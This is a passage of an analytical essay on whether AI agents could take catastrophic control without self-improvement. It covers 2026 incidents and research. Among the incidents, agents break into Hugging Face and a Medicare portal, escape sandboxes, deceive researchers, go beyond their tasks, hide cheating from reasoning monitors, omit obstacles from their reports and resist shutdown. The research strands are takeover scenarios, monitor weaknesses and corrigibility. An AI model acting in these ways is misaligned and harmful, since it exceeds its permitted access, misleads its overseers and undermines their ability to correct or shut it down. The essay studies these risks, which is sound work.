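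The setup also mattered because nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, and an agent in a hacking exercise might reasonably expect that it is supposed to carry out attacks. The institute isn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. If an agent thought the reviewer was fictional, its behavior is less alarming as evidence of its goals, but the danger to the reviewer is the same.

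Human hackers also use fake identities and planted code, and a language model will have been trained on accounts of these tactics. Imitation may therefore explain how the agent attacked, but the need to solve the challenge better explains why it attacked. Explaining this behavior doesn't require assuming that the agent had a lasting goal. One agent did leave messages and accounts for other agents to use, but those agents were working on the same challenge.

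### From finishing a task to seeking lasting power

The case for Goal Pursuit is stronger now than when researchers had only imagined scenarios. Some agents gather access, credentials and help from other agents when these are useful, sometimes against instructions. But Goal Pursuit is the claim that this is likely across a wide range of agents, and several models in *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* did it rarely or never. Of the goals on Bostrom's list, the evidence is fairly good for acquiring resources but much weaker for self-preservation, because resistance to shutdown largely disappears when people give clear instructions or the task is over.

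Thorstad considers an argument based on these results: some current models resist shutdown in some situations, so some future models probably will too, and therefore some will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He accepts the first two claims but not the third. Nothing the models did in Palisade's test could cause significant harm. It was a single study of a single task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the models it tested.

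He wrote this in June 2026, and the events of July weaken some of these objections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did significant harm, and the two incidents involved models from two companies. But the last step of the argument is still missing. A catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve, as Thorstad notes. For example, an agent that wants to pass a test needs somebody to keep running it. No agent in these studies is known to have sought permanent control over people, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about.

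That isn't strong evidence that none would. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would behave well until then, and most of these tasks were too short for lasting power to be useful. Dangerous pursuit is a claim about only some misaligned agents, and a task drive might also be enough for it if the task is large, the permitted methods fail and people are in the way. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents attacked a company for a test score, although the power they sought was far short of control over humanity.

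## How agents could gain enough power without improving themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into one company's private records, but the Sufficient power premise requires enough power to threaten human control. Without an intelligence explosion, agents would have to get that power another way.

Bales and colleagues use "supercapability" to mean being far better than any person at tasks that bring power, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons or trading stocks. A system could be supercapable without one unified kind of intelligence. Because software is easy to copy, they also consider "supernumerosity", in which many capable AIs gain power together even though none is extraordinary. The remaining possibility is that people hand power to AIs.

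Supernumerosity depends on having many copies and on the copies cooperating, and either could fail without the other. That makes four routes.

| Route | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Developers raise capability | People keep making agents better, and the skills they improve are ones that bring power |
| Many copies run at once | There is enough hardware, and many agents can usefully share the work |
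| Agents coordinate | Agents can communicate, want compatible things and keep their plans from people |
| People hand over tasks and authority | AI is useful enough for people to let it decide, and they don't or can't take the decisions back |

The routes can combine. A company that trains a better agent will probably run more copies of it and trust it with more.

### Better agents from developers

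Even if an agent never changes its own code, its developers can replace it with a better one every few months. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tracks this progress by measuring each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't give a more exact figure.

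Sixteen hours is two working days, and gaining control of anything important would take much longer. Suppose a plan consists of ten two-day tasks, all of which must succeed, and the agent has a 50% chance at each. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it gets a second try at each task, its chance rises to 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. Second tries are common when an agent is debugging software, but an agent that fails to steal a password may have alerted the people it was stealing from.

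METR's tasks are mostly about software, and models do less well on a wider range of work. In a November 2026 test summarized in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research organization that follows AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

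Hacking can give an agent power more directly than most office work. A human reviewer stopped the agent that tried to plant malicious code during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but didn't access any private data. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded. Agents can therefore already break into some real organizations, but these cases don't show that they could keep what they gained for long or use it to gain much more.

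Anything the best agents can do will soon be cheap to do. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. An ability that only one laboratory can afford to use today could be available to thousands of customers in two years.

### How many copies could run at once

In his 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more intelligent than people could still defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

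He imagines an AI that appears around 2036 and can do more or less anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. He assumes that:

- training it takes 10³⁰ operations;
- running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The computing used for training could then run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. It could equally run about 300 million copies for a year each. This would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

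Karnofsky adjusted estimates from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing advanced AI will need. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the computation the report expected to be available in 2036. With the report's central estimate for running the AI, the same training computation would support only about 30 million copies for a year. He points out that the report's central assumptions together would give a higher total than his, because they have the AI arriving later and needing more computation to train.

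The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common yardstick. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that 480,000 H100 equivalents can perform about 10²⁵ operations a day when running models. At that rate, all 15 million would need nearly nine years to perform 10³⁰ operations, the size of the training run Karnofsky imagined. Training would take less time because it uses chips more efficiently than running models does, but a run of that size was still far out of reach. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this continued, the world's chips could perform 10³⁰ operations in a single year by about the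 end of 2027.

The cost of running a copy has also become harder to define, because recent models can think for a long time before they answer. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so dividing the two gives about 80 million "digital workers". However, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software tasks that take a person one hour. By this measure, its daily output was equal to that of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

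Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, which suggests a problem for Karnofsky's argument. If the first AI with human-level abilities has to think for a very long time to match an expert, its developer won't be able to run nearly as many copies of it.

A newer estimate is much higher. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate the number of AI chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 through 2027. They then multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable current models. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many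 hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These estimates depend on data centers being ready for the chips, and Li and Bye warn that construction could cause delays. Still, the capacity to run agents is growing faster than the supply of hardware alone. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period.

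So the world may soon have enough hardware for AI to do the work of hundreds of millions of people, years before 2036. But Karnofsky was imagining copies of one AI that could do almost any remote job, all run by the company that made it. The agents in the new estimate would be spread among everyone who owns chips, and today's models can't do many of those jobs. His argument depends on AIs being both numerous and capable, and the hardware to run that many is arriving before the ability.

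### What more copies can and can't do

Many agents can search many computers for weaknesses at the same time, since each can work on a different machine, but they can't speed up a negotiation with one general by all talking to him at once. Epoch AI summarizes a similar argument that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

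In some kinds of work, agents can make up for small numbers by working faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world. At 50 times human speed, an agent could do almost a year's worth of thinking in a week, but it would still have to wait for a laboratory culture to grow or a two-day bank transfer to clear.

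Karnofsky expects the AIs to increase their own numbers. They could earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the same computers, which might lead to explosive growth. That research would be self-improvement, or something very close to it, so it can't be part of an argument about agents that don't improve themselves. Renting computers for extra copies is harder to classify. A copy is no more capable than the original, but a thousand copies can do things that one can't, and Salib treats copying as a way for an AI to improve itself. This difficulty doesn't arise if people start the copies, and companies already have good commercial reasons to start as many as they can sell.

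### Whether agents would act together

A common reply to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because then all that matters is how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with ours. This is true, but it assumes the AIs would coordinate, which is the hardest part to establish. If 100 million misaligned agents ignored or obstructed each other, the result could be chaotic, but people wouldn't face the combined power of all 100 million.

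Coordination would be easier if most agents were copies of a few models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three most intelligent AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. Copies of one model also tend to have the same faults, and each can guess what the others will do. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model.

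Copies of an agent can still have different goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish its own task gains nothing by helping a copy with a different one, just as Salib's paperclip AI might not value clips that its successor makes. The Hugging Face agents could easily share a plan because they all had the same kind of test to pass. Copies that work for rival companies might have much less in common.

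Large groups of agents also have more trouble keeping a plan secret, though less so if their members are alike. Suppose 1,000 agents make a plan and each has a 1% chance of telling a human about it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tells is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 99%. People who run several different models therefore have a better chance of hearing about a plan than people who rely on a single model.

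To gain lasting power, a group of agents would also need somewhere safe to run, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests that agents could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers in their own names, or could stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their assigned work. From there they might earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons and take over computers elsewhere. They would mostly behave themselves until they had a good chance of winning, as people planning a revolution usually do.

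Karnofsky doesn't think limiting the number of AIs would remove the danger. If people ran only a few, there would be a lot of unused hardware, which he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could break into a few servers, make copies of itself and rent more computers with the help of human allies. The operation might look like an ordinary investment firm to outsiders.

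Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative and sets aside why the AIs would want to overthrow anyone. None of the steps is obviously impossible for agents with human abilities, since people already do most of them. Criminal organizations hide money, bribe officials and break into computers, but very few come close to governing a country, let alone the world. Karnofsky would reply that no criminal organization has 300 million members. That reply is good only if the agents would act as one organization.

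### From ability to power over a society

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society about as slowly as electricity or the internet did. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent new AI methods, companies build products with them, and people gradually adopt the products and reorganize their work around them. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators are slow to change.

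In a talk with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people might adapt by having custom software made for them. Testing the language model measures only the first stage, not whether the product is useful. For example, a model can pass a law exam without being able to do most of a lawyer's work, so Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam results and benchmarks.

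They make a separate point about power. A system's capability is what it can do, while its power is how much it can change its surroundings, and greater capability doesn't automatically bring more power. People today have about the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but are much more powerful, mainly because of their tools and institutions. An AI that people don't connect to anything has no power, however clever it is. It needs people to give it access and authority, which they normally do a little at a time. A system has to work reliably on small jobs before an organization trusts it with important ones. If it tends to take instructions too literally or to grab resources, people will probably notice this on a small job.

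In the tests described earlier, an agent has a clear goal, suitable tools and a score, and nobody is trying to beat it. Someone who wants power over a society, by contrast, faces people who disagree about what they want, change the rules and organize against whoever is winning. METR's tasks don't measure how well an agent copes with this, and a hacking challenge measures only a small part of that ability.

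In reply to the case that AI is a normal technology, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Electricity supports this objection by showing that slow adoption doesn't prevent dependence. People adopted it slowly and ended up depending on it for almost everything.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises a different worry: if AI takes over many kinds of mental work, it is not clear what work people will move into. Narayanan seems to expect AI to do so, and to take over most of the decisions that Apple's Tim Cook used to make. When machines replaced muscles in the Industrial Revolution, people moved into work that used their brains. This time, Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI, but a supervisor who no longer does the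 work may find it hard to tell when the AI is doing it badly.

Slow adoption also limits only agents that wait for people to adopt them. An agent that steals access or money doesn't need to earn an organization's trust first. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use the agents that broke into its systems. Authority would probably be much harder to steal, because an agent would keep it only as long as officials and employees went along. And a good record on small jobs is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if it is waiting for a bigger opportunity.

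Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff from the start of their essay, and they set out a worldview without replying to every opposing argument. That matters less here than in a debate about superintelligence, because the question here excludes self-improvement, the main cause of a fast takeoff. Without a fast takeoff, they give good reasons to doubt that higher test scores will soon give AI power over a society, but those reasons are less reassuring if people have already put AI in charge of important systems.

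### When people hand over control

Unlike the other routes, this one doesn't require agents to take control, because people hand it to them. Militaries might let AI control drones, as Bales and colleagues suggest, and companies might let it hire staff or set prices. A small part of this has already happened. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five US workers said that AI now did work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Most of them have probably handed over tasks but not authority. For example, someone who asks AI to draft a budget can still reject it, but they would give up authority if the budget took effect without anyone's approval.

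If people give authority to a misaligned agent, the earlier argument still applies, because instrumental convergence gives the agent a reason to keep that power. Karnofsky thinks people are likely to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. If so, the claim that agents could gain enough power is much easier to defend, since they don't have to win a conflict to get started.

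Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control even if no AI wants it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who depends on soldiers has to worry about what they will refuse to do.

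As AI replaces human labor and thought, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first may follow. It could happen like this:

1. A company replaces most of its staff with AI because this is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same or go out of business.
2. Wages become a small part of the economy, so people have less to spend and companies pay less attention to what they want.
3. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of workers, and becomes more responsive to those companies.
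4. AI produces most news and entertainment, which affects how people vote and whether they object to any of this.

Each change makes the next one easier. At every step, people may be acting sensibly and every AI may be doing exactly what its owner asked. By the end, people might still be able to turn the systems off, but they would lose their food supply, hospitals and banks if they did.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual process with a different ending, which she calls "accumulative" risk. In her account, AI causes many smaller problems, including manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unemployment. These weaken institutions and trust until a fairly modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilization can't recover. For instance, misinformation might prevent people from agreeing on an election result just as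 a cyberattack disrupts the banks, and a government that half the country rejects would struggle to deal with either. She contrasts accumulative risk with "decisive" risk, in which a sudden large event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, ends humanity's prospects.

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society may keep working efficiently but no longer for people's benefit, while in Kasirzadeh's it stops working. Neither scenario requires an agent that seeks power, and both could happen even if AI never improved itself.

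These arguments therefore rely very little on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Orthogonality allows for intelligent agents with terrible goals, but the AIs in these arguments could all have the goals their owners chose. Instrumental convergence gives agents a reason to want power, but these AIs gain influence because people find them useful. Kasirzadeh notes that the decisive view of superintelligence, by contrast, frequently depends on the two theses. The closest thing to instrumental convergence in the gradual scenarios is the behavior of companies and governments. They have very different aims, but all need money and influence, and AI helps them get both.

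A gradual loss of influence might stop before people lost all of it. Citizens would have years to tax AI companies and share out the money, or to own shares in them, and slow adoption would give them more time. AI would also have to replace nearly all human work before people stopped being necessary, and Epoch's test of six models suggests that this is still some way off. But people would have to use their political influence before they lost too much of it, and each loss may look too small to be worth a fight.

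### What people would lose

Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad, citing a paper by Bales, points out that there are different notions of disempowerment and that one could question whether the most problematic ones will occur. At least three situations could be called disempowerment.

| What people lose | What it might look like | Global and lasting harm? |
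|---|---|---|
| Most everyday decisions | AI runs companies and public services, but people can overrule or replace it | Not in itself |
| The ability to take decisions back | AI keeps people safe and comfortable, but they can't change how it runs things | Lasting, but people disagree about whether it is a harm |
| Safety and resources too | AI takes what people need to live, confines them or kills them | Yes |

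A person who lets a doctor choose their treatment loses power only in the first sense, and may be better off for it. People who lose power to AI systems in this sense still have control, because they can correct or shut down the systems. This loss would matter mainly as a step toward the second kind, for instance if people forgot how to do what the AI does.

Karnofsky is concerned about the third situation. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He considers the reply that AIs might deserve rights too, and would welcome a compromise that let both sides live together. But if AIs can defeat people completely, he expects the world to follow whatever goals the AIs happen to have, and those goals might give no weight to beauty or to preventing suffering. The third situation could also come about peacefully, if people became unnecessary and the systems stopped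 spending resources on them.

Some philosophers would deny that a future without humans has to be a catastrophe. Thorstad lists three possible reasons: creating additional people with good lives may not make the world better, our descendants might have suffered, or whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous. These reasons apply mainly to the loss of future generations and much less to the harm done to the billions of people alive at the time, so violent disempowerment would meet the Catastrophe premise on almost any view.

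The second situation is the hardest to judge. A world in which AI looks after everyone could be better than the present one if all that matters is how well people's lives go, but people who also value governing themselves would see it as a permanent loss. Even those who care only about welfare have reason to worry, because nobody could stop the AI if it began to treat people badly.

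## Whether people could correct such agents in time

A faulty AI system is tolerable if people find and fix the fault before it does lasting damage. The Failed correction premise is that people will fail to do this for some misaligned agents. Without an intelligence explosion, they would have more time, and there is a good case that they would succeed.

### The case for gradual correction

Developers decide when to train a new model, how much computing power to use and what the model may access. If they don't like what they see in one model, they can delay the next. Each new agent should then be only somewhat more capable than one that people have already studied.

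Agents with bad goals should also fail at small harmful acts first. A weak agent that tries to steal a password will often do it clumsily, and a reckless one will try before it is likely to succeed. Developers can then retrain the agent, limit its access or withdraw it. They can test the repair by putting the agent back in the same situation a thousand times, and an agent that doesn't improve itself won't undo the repair afterwards.

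How many chances people get to correct agents depends on how fast agents become more capable and how fast people respond. Suppose agents first cause noticeable trouble at some level of ability, could take lasting control at 16 times that level, and double in ability every four months. People then have four doublings, or 16 months. If they need six months to notice a failure, understand it and fix it, they can do so twice. If ability doubles every two months, they have eight months, which is enough for only one correction. These numbers are invented, but they show that correction can fail even without an intelligence explosion if people respond too slowly.

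Developers still decide how fast to improve AI, but AI now helps them go faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe much of the speedup comes from AI's help.

### Three months to report a break-in

An incident in Australia gives some idea of how fast people respond. Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that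 the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
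| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard about it | 92 |

By 24 September the government had told the public, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports.

This failure was arguably small, and people caught it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that, in response to the break-in, the government will require AI companies to report such incidents and will set up a regulator that can penalize them. But it plans to introduce the law only in 2027. Until then, companies can choose whether to tell anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament.

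The delays are harder to excuse. OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of old runs, and then took another 29 days to write to the agency. An agent that wanted to keep its access would have had 12 weeks to use it before the portal's owner knew. The same review has turned up many other cases. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. So people do find small failures that could serve as warnings, but sometimes months late.

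### Agents that behave well until they can win

Small failures come before large ones only if misaligned agents misbehave while they are weak. An agent that expects people to retrain it after a failed attempt has a reason to wait, and testing doesn't remove such agents.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate models. Eighty have acceptable goals, ten misbehave openly, and ten would misbehave only if they expected to get away with it. If a test catches nine of the ten that misbehave openly but none of the last group, 91 models pass. The last group makes up 10% of the candidates but 11% of the models that pass.

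However, a patient agent has to recognize every test. If researchers offer it 200 fake opportunities and it has a 2% chance of mistaking each for a real one, there is about a 98% chance that it will give itself away at least once. If it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that chance falls to 18%. Catching such an agent may be getting harder. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

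Monitoring agents during real work can catch problems that tests miss. In the autumn, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its isolated research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, but OpenAI found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. But earlier in 2026, The Straits Times reports, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this.

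An agent also needs a lasting goal in order to wait, and the agents in the 2026 incidents showed little sign of having one, so the worry about patient agents applies mostly to future systems.

### Whether the first decisive attempt must succeed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that trial and error can't solve the problem. People can study an AI while it is too weak to defeat them, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be around to improve them. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't reach the probe to fix it after launch.

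Part of this claim doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. If AI ever becomes able to take permanent control, there must be a first time it can, however slowly it got there. It is harder to say how much people will have learned by then. If the first dangerous agent is only slightly more capable than the last safe one, most of what people know about the safe one should still apply.

But an agent's behavior can change suddenly even if its abilities don't. Suppose an agent will try to seize control once its chance of success exceeds 30%, and that this chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. The agent will behave perfectly for 30 months and try to seize control in the 31st. Researchers studying it in month 29 would learn very little unless they could read its goals or trick it into thinking its chance of success had passed 30%.

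The same example also weakens the claim. An agent that tries as soon as its chance passes 30% will fail about 70% of the time, and people will then know what it was trying to do. Less patient agents would have tried and failed earlier. Without a jump, people are therefore likely, but not certain, to get some warning from a serious attempt that fails. If they learned nothing between attempts, their chance of surviving three of them would be 0.7³, or about 34%.

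So the claim holds only in a weaker form. Some failure will be the first that people can't reverse, but without a jump in capability there is less reason to think it will be the first failure they see.

Progress may be uneven even without self-improvement. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. Later stages of training kept making the models more useful in the meantime, so their overall ability grew more steadily than these figures suggest. Toby Ord also suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the pattern. Still, a developer whose last few models were similar shouldn't assume that the next one will be too.

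### Whether companies would stop

Correction also requires somebody to delay or withdraw a valuable product while rivals carry on. Companies did this several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

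OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

These decisions count against the view that competition makes correction impossible. OpenAI paused in September before any disaster had forced it to, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". But the interruptions were short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

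OpenAI's own rules are stricter as written. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for OpenAI to halt further development once a model reaches the highest level of hacking ability, until the company has specified good enough safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September, and OpenAI has since released several more models that meet it. This may be consistent with the rules, because OpenAI says it has built the safeguards, but the company itself decides whether they are good enough.

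Anthropic weakened its promises during the year but acted more cautiously. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. People who worry about competition would predict this, since a company without a lead has the most to lose by stopping.

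On 30 November, however, Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. WPXI reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons.

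Readers disagreed about how much the delay meant. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished the initial training of some models and be moving on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if so, somebody inside the company would probably say so publicly.

The company says six weeks is a lot in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after losing six weeks, and would not be after losing a year, so these delays are weak evidence of what it would do if a fault took a year to fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't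 build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

Shared rules would make it easier for a company to stop, because it wouldn't fall behind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for such rules, which is evidence that competition makes it harder for them to stop on their own. No binding rules were in place by December 2026, and getting every leading developer to agree on any is likely to be hard, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

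### Doing without the agents

A company or country that wants to switch a system off may depend on it too much to do so. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of work by a person. Switching off the agents would remove about three quarters of the company's labor if both kinds of workday were equally valuable. The loss would probably be smaller, because agents often do work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

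The September pause is better evidence because it also covered OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models, and the company managed without them for 11 days. A hospital might find such a pause harder, especially if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Gradual disempowerment would make pausing harder still.

People can depend on AI without depending on any one model, though. If a model has a dangerous fault, its users can go back to an older version or switch to a competitor's model. Neither option works if every available model has the same fault, and going back also fails if the older version has the fault and nobody noticed.

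### Repairs that hide a fault

When developers catch an agent lying, they can train it until the lies stop appearing, but the agent may have either become honest or learned which lies people catch. For example, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model cheated somewhat less, but it also learned to cheat without writing down the plan, so the monitor that read its reasoning missed most of the remaining cheating.

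The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to judge a repair from outside. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI held that model back partly because of how it reported its work to users. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol more often omit obstacles they ran into from their reports on their work. In early tests, they were also easier to persuade to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it has adjusted when the models refuse and is still investigating the omissions.

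GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much more honest than the model OpenAI shelved, but OpenAI released it with a related fault whose cause the company didn't yet know. OpenAI did publish the fault, and it built a central system called Control Room that watches the models' tasks and can stop them. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within its assignment and to be honest about its limitations.

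Developers can check for hidden faults by keeping some tests out of training. If an agent has only learned to pass the tests it trained on, it should do worse on the ones it hasn't seen. This works until the agent can recognize those tests too.

### Corrigibility

Correcting agents would be easier if they didn't resist. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such an agent would let people shut it down, wouldn't deceive or manipulate them, and would repair its off switch if it broke or report the fault. It would also make sure that any agents it created were corrigible. This last requirement matters less for agents that build no successors, so corrigibility is a little easier to achieve without self-improvement.

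The obvious method is to reward the agent for being shut down, but any size of reward creates a problem. If the agent values shutdown less than finishing its task, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown switch. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get them to press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If it values the two equally, it has no reason to keep the switch working.

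### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) suggests a different approach, in which the agent wants what people want but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the agent can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person, who will either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the person knows which value is correct.

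| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The agent does best by leaving the switch in the person's hands, because the person will use it only when the action would be harmful. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

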